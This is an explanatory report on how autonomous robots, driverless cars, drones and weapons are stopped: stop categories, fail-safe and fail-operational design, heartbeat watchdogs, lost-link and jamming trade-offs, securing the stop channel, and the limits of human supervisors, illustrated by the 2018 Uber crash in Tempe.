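# Stopping Autonomous Robots in Manufacturing, Transport and Warfare

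## Autonomous robots in use and what stopping one involves

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses what to do next and physically does it without a person directing each action. Factory arms, warehouse vehicles, driverless cars, drones and some weapons do this for at least part of their work. Any of them can injure people or damage property, so the people who build and run them also add ways to stop them, such as a red stop button, a scanner that halts the robot when someone walks too close, a radio command to turn back, or brakes that engage when a signal is lost.

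Stopping an autonomous robot is more complicated than switching off a drill. The person responsible for stopping it may be in another building, in charge of many machines at once, or absent. Some machines also become more dangerous when they lose power. An aircraft falls, and a car that halts in a fast lane may cause the collision that the stop was meant to prevent.

### What is in use

Industrial robots are the oldest group and the best counted. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that a record five million were in use in 2025, up 9% in a year and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 new robots in 2025, 59% of them in China. The federation expects yearly installations to reach 806,000 in 2029.

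Not all of the five million robots are autonomous in any strong sense. The International Federation of Robotics uses the definition from ISO, the international standards organisation: an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". An arm that repeats a weld path a technician taught it meets that definition, and so does an arm that uses a camera to find loose parts in a bin. The difference matters less to a person standing next to the arm, because either kind can move unexpectedly. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US workplace-safety agency's technical manual, notes that robot programs are often complex and that some movements are so rare that nobody expects them.

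Mobile robots are harder to count. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), suppliers sold 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, just under half of all professional service robots sold. This figure covers one year's sales by a sample of 238 suppliers and is not scaled up to the whole industry, so it cannot be added to the factory stock. FreightWaves' *Amazon robots are on course to outnumber its human workers* (2025) reported Amazon's announcement of its millionth robot. The company's robots were spread over more than 300 facilities, and it employed 1.56 million people at the time. According to GeekWire's *Amazon's robot workforce hits 1 million*, one software system, DeepFleet, directs the robots' traffic.

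Humanoid robots get a lot of attention relative to their numbers. Suppliers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, many of them to research institutions or companies collecting training data, the federation's secretary general told Reuters (*Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, 2026). Carmakers are running pilots with a handful to a few dozen robots per plant.

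There are even fewer driverless cars, but they operate among people who never agreed to be near them. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, is the largest US operator with current figures available. In a recall letter of June 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, NHTSA (2026), counted 3,871 units of Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. Ramirez, in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, a Reuters item of October, gives a similar figure of 4,000 cars in 15 US cities. Ramirez also reports a plan for 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, but this rests on unnamed sources and is much less certain. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used state regulator's data to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. He also found that nearly half of the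 miles were driven without a passenger, so nobody in the car could notice something going wrong.

There is no comparable census of drones and autonomous weapons. Aviation registers list aircraft but do not record how much of the flying a person does, and armed forces seldom disclose how many of their weapons, once activated, can select and attack a target without further human intervention. Any global total is therefore best treated as a guess.

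### Autonomy belongs to the task

Calling a whole machine autonomous obscures which parts of a job it does on its own. BTW Media's *Amazon robotics at one million machines*, a trade commentary, makes this point about Amazon's fleet, which mixes machines with very different jobs. A Hercules unit follows a structured grid, lifts a stack of shelves and carries it to a worker without help, but does none of the work that follows. The federation counts a humanoid only if it operates autonomously in surroundings designed for people, yet it also reports that most present applications are specialised and often need teleoperation, meaning that a person steers the robot from a distance. Both statements can be true if, say, the robot keeps its own balance while a person guides its hands.

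For the purpose of stopping a machine, then, the thing to know is what a person can do about its next action. There are three arrangements:

- **A person approves each action.** The machine proposes and waits. If the person does nothing, nothing happens.
- **A person watches and can intervene.** The machine acts by itself, and a supervisor, on site or remote, is expected to notice trouble and step in. If the supervisor does nothing, the machine carries on.
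- **No person can intervene.** The link is down, or nobody is looking, or the event is over before anyone could react.

Military writers usually describe these three arrangements as having a human in, on or out of the loop. The move from approving to watching is important because it changes what happens when the human is distracted. A machine that needs approval waits, while one that is only being watched keeps going with nobody ready to stop it. Until the watcher's attention returns, the human is out of the loop, even if the staffing plan lists a supervisor.

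Machines move between these arrangements quickly. In a hypothetical example, a factory technician stands inside the fence and uses a handheld controller to teach an arm a new path. The arm is in what OSHA calls manual mode, so each movement needs her command. Five minutes later she has stepped out, closed the gate and started automatic running, and she watches the first few parts come through with her hand near the stop button. Then somebody calls her to another machine, and the arm keeps running the same program with nobody at the button.

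A drone can quickly go from human supervision to autonomy. Its operator may have to approve a target over a video link, but if jamming breaks the link, the drone may turn home or continue, depending on how it was designed. A driverless car can change in the other direction. It drives itself until it meets a blocked lane, then waits for a remote employee to confirm a way round before driving on. A claim that a system is "human-supervised" is therefore of little use unless it specifies when and for which task. The International Federation of Robotics said in January, in its list of trends for 2026, that it expects AI-driven autonomy to make testing and human oversight both harder and more necessary.

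### The five steps of a stop

Every stop, whether a person or a device starts it, follows the same steps: notice the danger, decide to stop, send the command, end the motion, and keep the machine stopped. Each step depends on the one before it, so good brakes don't help if the machine's sensors miss the obstacle.

**Notice.** A person or a sensor has to notice that something is wrong, and some sensors can do so earlier than others. OSHA lists contact sensors, which respond only to touch, when the robot has already reached the person, and proximity sensors, which respond only inside a preset distance. Cameras and laser scanners have a longer range but cannot detect someone hidden behind a parked car. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with no safety operator aboard hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported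 minor injuries. The regulator opened an investigation, but the facts in its opening summary (NHTSA, 2026) are not enough to determine whether the car could have stopped or should have been going slower near a school at drop-off time. They do show that a blocked view leaves little time for the remaining steps in stopping.

**Decide.** Detecting a hazard and deciding to stop for it are separate steps, as a Waymo recall from May 2026 illustrates. NHTSA (2026) said the software might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. The slowing suggests that the system had detected something unusual. If so, the failure was in how it responded. Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) includes an event on 20 April in which a car met an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car was unoccupied, so no passenger could object. The June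 recall concerned cars that might enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving. The short defect description for that recall doesn't make clear whether the software failed to recognise the closure or recognised it and carried on.

In a factory, a stop command may travel along a few metres of wire. A command from a remote supervisor crosses a radio or mobile network, which adds delay and can fail altogether. Engineers call that failure a lost link. One safeguard is a heartbeat, a signal sent repeatedly to the machine, which takes a preset action if the signal stops.

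**Ending the motion** depends on brakes, motors and gravity. According to OSHA, electric robots can stop more quickly and safely in an emergency than pneumatic or hydraulic ones, and an arm may drop on a worker when a hydraulic line loses pressure. Cutting the power is therefore separate from ending the motion, and standards sort machine stops by whether the power goes off at once, after braking, or not at all.

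A machine that has been stopped must also be kept stopped, which people tend to forget because the emergency seems to be over. A worker who reaches into a halted robot is relying on nobody restarting it from outside the fence and on no stored energy moving it. OSHA lists capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders as sources of such energy. On a public road, however, a car that stays stopped can itself be the hazard, as when a blackout in San Francisco left driverless cars standing in traffic.

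Who or what performs each step depends on the kind of stop. In an emergency stop, a person notices the problem, decides to stop the machine and activates the stop. In a protective stop, a safety device performs these steps automatically, for example when a gate opens. An override is a human command that takes precedence over what the machine would otherwise do. It also requires the first three steps, even if the machine never stops.

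### How far a machine travels before it stops

The first three steps take time, and the machine keeps moving while they happen. If it travels at speed *v* and the delay before braking is *t*, it covers a distance *vt* before the brakes do anything. Then it slows. With a constant deceleration *a*, it needs a further *v*²/(2*a*) to reach a standstill. Together:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

The corresponding total stopping time, from the first sign of danger to the end of hazardous motion, is *t* + *v*/*a*.

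In this example, a car travelling at 13.4 m/s (30 mph) brakes hard at 7 m/s². An onboard monitor reacts in 0.3 seconds and a remote person in 2 seconds. All the figures are assumptions chosen to illustrate the calculation, which the table repeats at twice the speed.

| Speed | Delay | Travelled before braking | Travelled while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.4 m/s | 0.3 s | 4.0 m | 12.8 m | about 17 m |
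| 13.4 m/s | 2 s | 26.8 m | 12.8 m | about 40 m |
| 26.8 m/s | 0.3 s | 8.0 m | 51.3 m | about 59 m |
| 26.8 m/s | 2 s | 53.6 m | 51.3 m | about 105 m |

At the lower speed, the total stopping time is about 2.2 seconds with the monitor and 3.9 seconds with the remote person. The difference in outcome is greater than the stopping distances suggest. If a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead, the monitored car stops with about 3 metres to spare, but the remotely supervised car hits the pedestrian at the full 30 mph because it has not begun to brake. Even with 30 metres of room, it would still hit them at about 11.6 m/s, or 26 mph. Allowing the remote person two seconds is also optimistic, because they would have to be alert and looking at the right picture when the trouble began.

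Doubling the speed doubles the distance covered during the delay and quadruples the braking distance, so a quicker reaction helps a fast machine but cannot replace a lower speed. A wet road lengthens the braking distance by reducing the deceleration, *a*. If *a* is only 4 m/s², the monitored car at 30 mph needs about 26 metres to stop instead of 17.

The formula assumes steady braking, but a robot arm's deceleration varies with its load and position. It also assumes that standing still is safe, which is false for an aeroplane in flight. For a weapon already on its way, the limit is the time left before impact, since the operator's command has to arrive and take effect by then. The formula leaves out the fifth step.

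The largest uncertainty, though, is in *t*. Two seconds assumes a supervisor who is paying attention. If nobody is, and no device detects the problem instead, the delay has no upper limit and the machine travels until it finishes its task or hits something, even if its brakes work perfectly. A later step can also fail. If a weapon is beyond radio range, a commander may notice the mistake and decide to call off the attack but have no way to send the order. The question for each kind of machine is therefore which of the five steps fails when nobody is supervising.

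## Choosing what the machine does when told to stop and when the signal is lost

Engineers decide in advance what a machine does when someone presses its stop button. They must also decide what it does if the link is down and the stop command can't reach it.

### Stop categories

Two electrical standards for machinery sort stops into the same three categories. One is IEC 60204-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and the other is NFPA 79, from the US National Fire Protection Association. The trade magazine Control Design gives the NFPA definitions, which refer to power at the actuators, meaning the motors or cylinders that move the machine:

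- **Category 0** removes the power immediately. Engineers call this an uncontrolled stop.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the machine brakes and removes it once the machine has stopped.
- **Category 2** brakes in the same way but leaves the power on.

An uncontrolled stop can still involve brakes. On many robot arms, springs press the brakes on and electricity holds them off, so a power cut applies them. But the arm loses coordination between its joints. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint of the company's arm brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, and the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path, which matters if an engineer planned that path to clear a fixture or somebody's head.

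Cutting the power at once isn't always the quickest way to stop a machine. Suppose a cart is rolling at 2 m/s and has no brake except its own motor. If it loses power and coasts, slowing by 0.2 m/s every second, it rolls another 10 metres. If the motor slows it by 2 m/s every second, it stops in 1 metre. The magazine Control Design gives the example of a rolling mill that holds metal sheet under high tension. A sudden loss of power leaves the tension on and the sheet may break, while a category 1 stop, which keeps the power on until the machine has stopped, can lower the tension gradually. For a fire, the magazine recommends category 0, which cuts the power at once.

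An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the emergency-stop standard usually cited as ISO 13850, leaves the choice between them to a risk assessment. Category 2 is unsuitable because it keeps the motors powered, so a software fault could move the machine while the person who pressed the button is reaching into it.

Category 2 is useful for short pauses in normal work, when restarting the motors would waste effort. The European Union's machinery regulation calls this an operational stop and requires the control system to monitor and maintain it, so that the machine can't start creeping unnoticed.

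### Emergency stops and protective stops

A stop's category describes what happens to the power. A person triggers an emergency stop, while a safety device triggers a protective stop, and either kind can be category 0 or 1. *Robot stopping functions*, a page from a safety manual on ManualsLib, describes a robot whose installer can choose either category for each kind of stop.

ISO requires an emergency stop to work at all times, respond to a single human action and override everything else the machine is doing, without disabling other protection such as fire suppression. The stop stays in force until somebody resets it by hand, and the reset must not itself restart the machine. ISO also requires the design to let a person decide whether to press the button without considering what will happen next, so the designer has to work out the consequences beforehand.

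A protective stop is narrower than an emergency stop. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, compares the two in an extract from the 2025 ISO standard for robot installations. The emergency stop must end all hazardous functions, while the protective stop must end those the protective device is there to control. Standards grade the reliability of safety functions by performance level, from a to e (the highest). By default, the protective stop needs level d and the emergency stop only level c.

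The red button gets the lower grade because a light curtain, which detects anyone who breaks a row of light beams, has to work every time a worker steps through it. The button is used when other protection has failed and somebody has noticed in time. ISO therefore treats it as an addition to guards and sensors, never as a replacement for them. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, a set of company rules, requires both kinds of stop on every robot system and requires the emergency stop to be independent.

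### A procedure for choosing the safe state

The engineer can start by listing what could still hurt somebody after the power goes off:

- **Momentum.** A heavy vehicle keeps rolling and a saw blade keeps spinning.
- **Gravity.** A raised arm sinks, or a gripper lets go of its load. Under the European rules, a failure of the power supply or network connection must not let any moving part or held piece fall.
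- **Loss of balance or lift.** A humanoid falls over and a drone drops.
- **Surrounding traffic.** Another vehicle may hit a stopped car, and a stationary robot in a corridor may block a fire exit.
- **The payload.** A warhead can stay live after the vehicle carrying it has stopped, and molten metal stays hot.

The next step is to compare the alternatives to switching the machine off. They differ mainly in how much of the machine has to be working.

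| Action | When it suits | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt and cut power | The machine is harmless at rest | Brakes | It drops a load, traps someone or blocks the way |
| Hold position under power | It must support a load or keep its balance | Power, motors and controller | A fault moves it, or the battery runs out |
| Retreat | Its present position is dangerous | Sensors, steering and a clear route | It hits something on the way |
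| Finish the task | A half-done job is worse than a finished one | Everything the task normally needs | The original fault affects the rest of the job |

Suppose a factory arm is holding a 15 kg casting over a bench with a vacuum gripper when a technician presses the stop button. If the stop cuts all power, the vacuum fails and the casting falls. If the arm holds its position under power, the casting stays up but the technician is standing beside live motors. A better design cuts power to the motors, lets spring brakes hold the arm, and gives the gripper its own power supply. ISO allows this, noting that equipment such as magnetic chucks, which grip metal parts, may need to keep running during an emergency stop.

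Now suppose the arm has pinned the technician against the bench. The brakes that hold up the casting also hold the arm against her, and she needs it to back off. ISO permits an emergency stop to include reversing the motion. ISO's *Robotics*, the industrial-robot standard revised in 2025, also has a clause on moving a robot without drive power, which matters to anyone trying to free her by hand. A machine may therefore need its stop button to trigger different safe states in different situations, or at least a way for people to escape when it triggers the wrong one.

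The chosen action also needs a fallback, because a vehicle can't retreat if the fault that caused the stop has disabled its steering. The engineer can rank the possible actions, list the parts each one needs, and have the machine take the highest-ranked action whose parts still work. The lowest-ranked action should need as few parts as possible. The ranking may also depend on the surroundings, since a delivery robot can halt on a pavement but shouldn't halt on a railway crossing.

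### Fail-safe and fail-operational designs

A fail-safe machine becomes harmless when a part fails. In a spring brake, for example, the spring applies the brake if the cable breaks. A fail-operational machine must keep working after a failure, either because it has no harmless state or because it needs time to reach one.

Fail-safe designs are much easier to check. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, cite a reference design by Siemens, their employer, in which two monitored switches called contactors cut power to the motors. The calculated rate of dangerous failure for that part of the system is 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about once in 79,000 years of running. Engineers have an accepted method for calculating this rate from component data. Ding and colleagues had no comparable figure for the software that keeps a humanoid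 upright, so they didn't claim a safety rating for their whole installation.

Fail-operational designs rely on spare parts, but a spare helps less when one fault can disable both it and the original. Suppose a steering computer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during an hour's drive. If failures were independent, two computers would both fail in about one drive in 100 million. But they may share a power supply or a software bug. Ding and colleagues give 10% as a conservative allowance for failures with a common cause. With that allowance, both computers fail in about one drive in 100,000, so the second computer cuts the risk tenfold rather than ten-thousandfold.

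Some machines only have to keep working for a few seconds after a failure. The European Union requires that if power-assisted steering loses its supply, the machine must remain steerable for as long as it takes to stop. The steering therefore has to be fail-operational only until the machine stops, when an ordinary parking brake can hold it.

### Heartbeats and how long to wait

A stop command sent by radio may arrive too late or never. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes a robot that went out of range just before it could receive the STOP command. Its motor controller kept executing the last message it had received.

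A heartbeat avoids this by sending repeated signals, each of which restarts a timer on the machine called a watchdog. If the timer runs out, the machine takes its preset action, even when no stop message arrives. In Field Notes, operators also had to hold down a button to keep the robot moving, so letting go stopped it.

A heartbeat shows only that whatever sends it is still running. If the radio generates the signal, it continues after the control program has frozen, and if the control program generates it, it continues while the supervisor is away. Requiring someone to hold down a button gives better evidence that a person is present, though that person may be looking elsewhere.

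Setting the timer involves a trade-off. A short wait causes false stops whenever a few signals go missing, and a long wait lets the machine travel further after a real loss. If each signal has a chance *p* of being lost, independently of the others, the average number of signals before *n* are missed in a row is:

*N* = (1/*pⁿ* − 1)/(1 − *p*)

The table applies this to a machine that moves at 2 m/s, is sent 10 signals a second and loses 5% of them at random. The figures are illustrative.

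| Missed signals before stopping | Wait | Distance travelled before braking | Average time between false stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 s | 0.6 m | 14 minutes |
| 4 | 0.4 s | 0.8 m | 4.7 hours |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 1.0 m | 3.9 days |

Waiting for five missed signals instead of three lets the robot travel 0.4 metres further before it stops, but makes false stops 400 times rarer. That seems worthwhile unless a person is likely to be within those 0.4 metres. In a warehouse with 100 such robots, one would still stop unnecessarily about every 56 minutes, and someone may have to walk over and reset it each time.

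Real losses tend to come in bursts, so a calculation that treats each loss as independent is too optimistic. When a forklift parks in front of the antenna or another device starts transmitting, many signals in a row are lost. Suppose the average loss is still 5%, but after one lost signal the next has a 50% chance of being lost too. The machine then misses three in a row about every 16 seconds and five in a row about every 64 seconds. Waiting for five missed signals rather than three now reduces false stops fourfold instead of 400-fold. Sending signals more often doesn't help much, because one obstruction blocks all of them. The 50% is an assumption, and an engineer would have to measure the real pattern on site.

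*Robust Immersive Telepresence and Mobile Telemanipulation* (2023) reports that the NimbRo team's robot paused its arms during a robotics competition when commands came more than 100 milliseconds late. This happened seven times in the qualification run, during intervals of unsteady radio delivery. The team then sent the arm commands redundantly, and the count fell to two in the next day's run and one in the last. Radio conditions may also have differed between the days, so the whole drop can't be credited to redundancy. A second route is still a sensible way to handle such intervals, as long as the same obstruction doesn't block both routes.

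Networks can create bursts of their own. *When Discovery Becomes a Storm* (2026) examines robots running ROS 2, a common software framework, as they start up on a shared wireless channel. Late messages trigger repair messages, which take up more of the channel and cause further delays. Experiments in 90 two-computer set-ups broadly matched the researchers' model. The experiments measured start-up traffic, not stop signals, but the same congestion could delay a heartbeat sent on that channel.

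Two other projects tested stops over a radio link:

- Ding and colleagues cut the link to a humanoid in four ways, three times each. It came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. The watchdog accounted for at most 0.19 seconds of the delay, and the robot's own stopping took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, so a shorter timeout would have gained little. Twelve successes are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence.
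- *Athena* (2026) describes a tracked rescue robot whose remote emergency stop cuts the power after 300 milliseconds without a message. The researchers switched it a thousand times in each of five radio conditions, including through a building wall, and report that it worked reliably. They never tested it at more than 12 metres, and they timed how long the power took to come back on, so the result says little about distant robots.

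Ding and colleagues put their worst-case response at about 1.1 seconds, but their figures add up to that only with the normal network delay of up to 39 milliseconds. With the full watchdog wait, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds, which matches the slowest trial. Anyone using the worst-case time to decide how far people should stand from the robot needs the longer figure.

### The lost-link dilemma

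When the watchdog timer runs out, the machine can't determine why the signal was lost. The supervisor's tablet may have a flat battery, a concrete wall may be in the way, or somebody may be jamming the radio by transmitting noise on its frequency. Anyone with a jammer can halt a machine that stops whenever it loses the signal. If the machine carries on instead, the supervisor can't recall it, and someone with a jammer can block the override.

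The European Union requires remote-controlled machinery to stop automatically if it detects no validation signal within a set time. This is reasonable in a factory or warehouse, where an unplanned halt usually does little harm and the signal is more likely to be interrupted by a parked forklift than by an attacker.

The dilemma is less severe for a machine that can protect people without the link. A warehouse vehicle that still detects people and brakes for them is much less dangerous when the signal is lost than one that relies on a person watching a screen. The same regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery to perform its safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor is giving orders. It also bars such machinery from operating when its supervisory function is inactive, but it defines that function as "non permanent surveillance", so it is unclear whether a dropout of a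 few seconds counts as inactive.

As a compromise between halting and carrying on, the machine can slow down and wait before halting, go back to where the link last worked, or continue to a preset place. Aircraft follow lost-link procedures of this sort because they can't halt in the air. These compromises reduce the harm from losing the link by accident, but someone who knows the rule can still exploit it. For example, an attacker can jam the link to make a drone abandon its task if it is programmed to fly home when the link is lost.

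The risk of letting a robot carry on after the signal is lost depends on whether the loss is accidental or deliberate. Suppose a supervisor needs to stop a robot once in every 1,000 hours of running. The chance of needing to stop it during a given 10-second gap is about 1 in 360,000, so carrying on through a short accidental loss seems to add very little risk. That average doesn't apply when someone jams the link to prevent a stop, because they will choose the 10 seconds when the supervisor needs it. With weapons, the people under attack have a strong reason to jam the link. A designer who wants the weapon to work despite jamming will be tempted to let it carry on without a signal, but then the supervisor can't abort the attack.

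### Securing the stop channel

An attacker may also send a false stop. *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015), a study of the remotely operated surgical robot Raven II, warned that an attacker could abuse the emergency stop to make the robot unusable, and showed that an outsider could take over its controls. The study is more than a decade old and tested one robot, but the problem of checking who sent a command applies to any machine that takes orders over a network. Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety*, a trade article that relies largely on vendors, reports that companies now connect once-separate safety systems to their wider networks, where attackers can reach them. ISO added cybersecurity requirements to its industrial-robot standard in 2025.

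In a fixed installation, a wired emergency stop avoids most of the problem. According to *Light Communication for Controlling Industrial Robots* (2022), the emergency stop is typically pure hardware, on a separate line from the one that steers the robot. Tampering with it generally takes physical access, and nobody needs a password to use it.

A roaming robot can't trail a wire, so its remote stop needs authentication, a check that the message came from an authorised sender. The sender usually attaches a code calculated from the message and a secret key, and the receiver uses its own key to verify the code. The message should also carry a number or a time, so that the receiver can reject an old command that someone has recorded and sent again. PROFIsafe, the industrial safety protocol that Ding and colleagues used, uses message numbers, a watchdog and a checksum to catch lost, late or damaged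 messages, but a checksum that needs no secret key doesn't show who sent the message.

Checking a code should take a small fraction of a second. The serious delays come from logging in, agreeing on a new key, or asking a distant server whether the supervisor's credentials are valid. A robot moving at 2 m/s travels 10 metres during a five-second login. The supervisor's equipment should therefore complete these steps at the start of the shift and use the heartbeat to confirm that the connection is still ready. Lockouts after several failed attempts shouldn't apply to the stop command, because a person in a panic may well make mistakes.

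How strictly a machine should check a stop command depends on whether ignoring a real command or obeying a false one does more harm. On a factory robot, ignoring a real one is usually worse, which is why anyone nearby can press the red button but restarting takes a deliberate reset. Automation World describes a remote stop system from the manufacturer IDEC that requires a manual reset of the machine, because a person restarting it from a distance may not see a worker in a blind spot. For an aircraft, a false command to end the flight could be as deadly as a missed one, so a design that accepts stops from almost anyone would be reckless.

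Designers can also authenticate the heartbeat itself. The supervisor then stops the machine by no longer sending the heartbeat, and an attacker without the key can't forge permission to continue. This works only if the machine halts when the heartbeat stops, so a jammer can still stop the machine.

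## Deciding whether a person or a monitor triggers the stop

A fast, secure stop channel works only if a person or a device triggers it. A person can recognise dangers the designer didn't foresee, such as a burning smell or a child climbing onto a delivery robot. A device can react in a fraction of a second and doesn't get tired. Most machines can be stopped by either, so the designer has to decide which dangers to leave to the person.

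### What happens to people who only watch

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants where automatic controls ran the process and an operator stood by for abnormal conditions. She argued that the operator was still needed because written procedures can't cover everything that might happen. But she also thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

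Citing vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. The limit is probably different for a road, where there is more to look at. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to detect rare faults, which leaves open who will notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the attention problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

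Operators also lose skill when they only monitor. An experienced operator who has spent months watching may overcorrect when taking over and make the process oscillate, and usually has to take over because something has already gone wrong. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to step in suddenly can't prepare this way. Pressing a stop button takes much less skill than steering a machine out of trouble, so a supervisor is more useful when the machine has a safe state to stop in.

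People monitor a machine less carefully when it seldom fails, a problem researchers call automation complacency. Automation bias is the related habit of accepting a machine's output over other evidence. It is one explanation for why Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

People can also fail to intervene while watching the hazard. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers in cars whose automation was highly reliable but imperfect. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking straight at the object, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

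### How long drivers take to respond

Most measurements of human response come from takeover experiments, in which a car drives itself and then signals the driver to take control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers. It measures takeover time from the signal to the driver's first deliberate input, usually when the wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%.

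One analysis in their review covers 520 cases from the literature. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds, long enough for a car at 30 mph to travel 36 metres. Four manufacturers reported faster takeovers in real cars, averaging 1.14 seconds over 1,143 cases. Takeover time also depends on conditions. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

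Averages also hide the slow drivers, whom a designer most needs to allow for. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), drivers in a simulator needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when nothing urgent was happening. The underlying study, Eriksson and Stanton's *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), found that a secondary task made responses slower and more variable. Drivers would presumably hurry more in an emergency. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 drivers reacted in 3.12 seconds on average (standard deviation 0.62) across 18 simulated scenarios, some critical and some not.

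Some cars leave far less time than that. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real vehicles in situations their lane-keeping couldn't handle. On average, one issued a takeover request 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. The simulator experiment in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) gave drivers 7 seconds' warning of a collision ahead. But Liang and colleagues note that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

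All these takeover times are measured from the car's takeover request, so they don't include the time a supervisor would need to notice the problem without one.

Remote supervisors face a network delay, see the road only through cameras and can't feel the car swerve. They may also be busy with another vehicle. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) covers the information they need on screen, and *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) covers the control centre they work in. Until someone measures remote response times for a particular system, it would be safer to treat the response times of drivers in the seat as a lower bound.

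### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, at 9:58 pm, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat, and it had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The victim, a 49-year-old woman, was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The table follows the timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

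| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
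| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the path; car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the path, too late to steer around; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds and gradual slowing is planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | None recorded | Operator turns the wheel |

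The sensors detected the woman in time. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it never identified that she was walking steadily across the road. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

Uber had programmed the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, the software held off braking for a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. Afterwards, it braked up to those limits only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded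 an alert and slowed the car gradually.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and begin to respond. The lower figure, 1.9 seconds before rounding, is counted from when the car came out of a curve 243 feet away. It seems low because the NTSB subtracted the full 2.1 seconds needed to brake, but a braking car travels only about half as far in that time as one moving at constant speed. The stopping-distance formula gives about 2.7 seconds.

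Removing the suppression alone might not have saved the pedestrian. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her when the suppression began. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But the software limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. These rough estimates ignore the extra time she would have had to walk clear. They suggest that the 4.4-second delay between detecting her and recognising that she was in the way mattered more than the suppression.

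The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber disabled it whenever the car drove itself. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and braked to below 10 mph before impact in the other three, but Volvo was testing its own system and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. In a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

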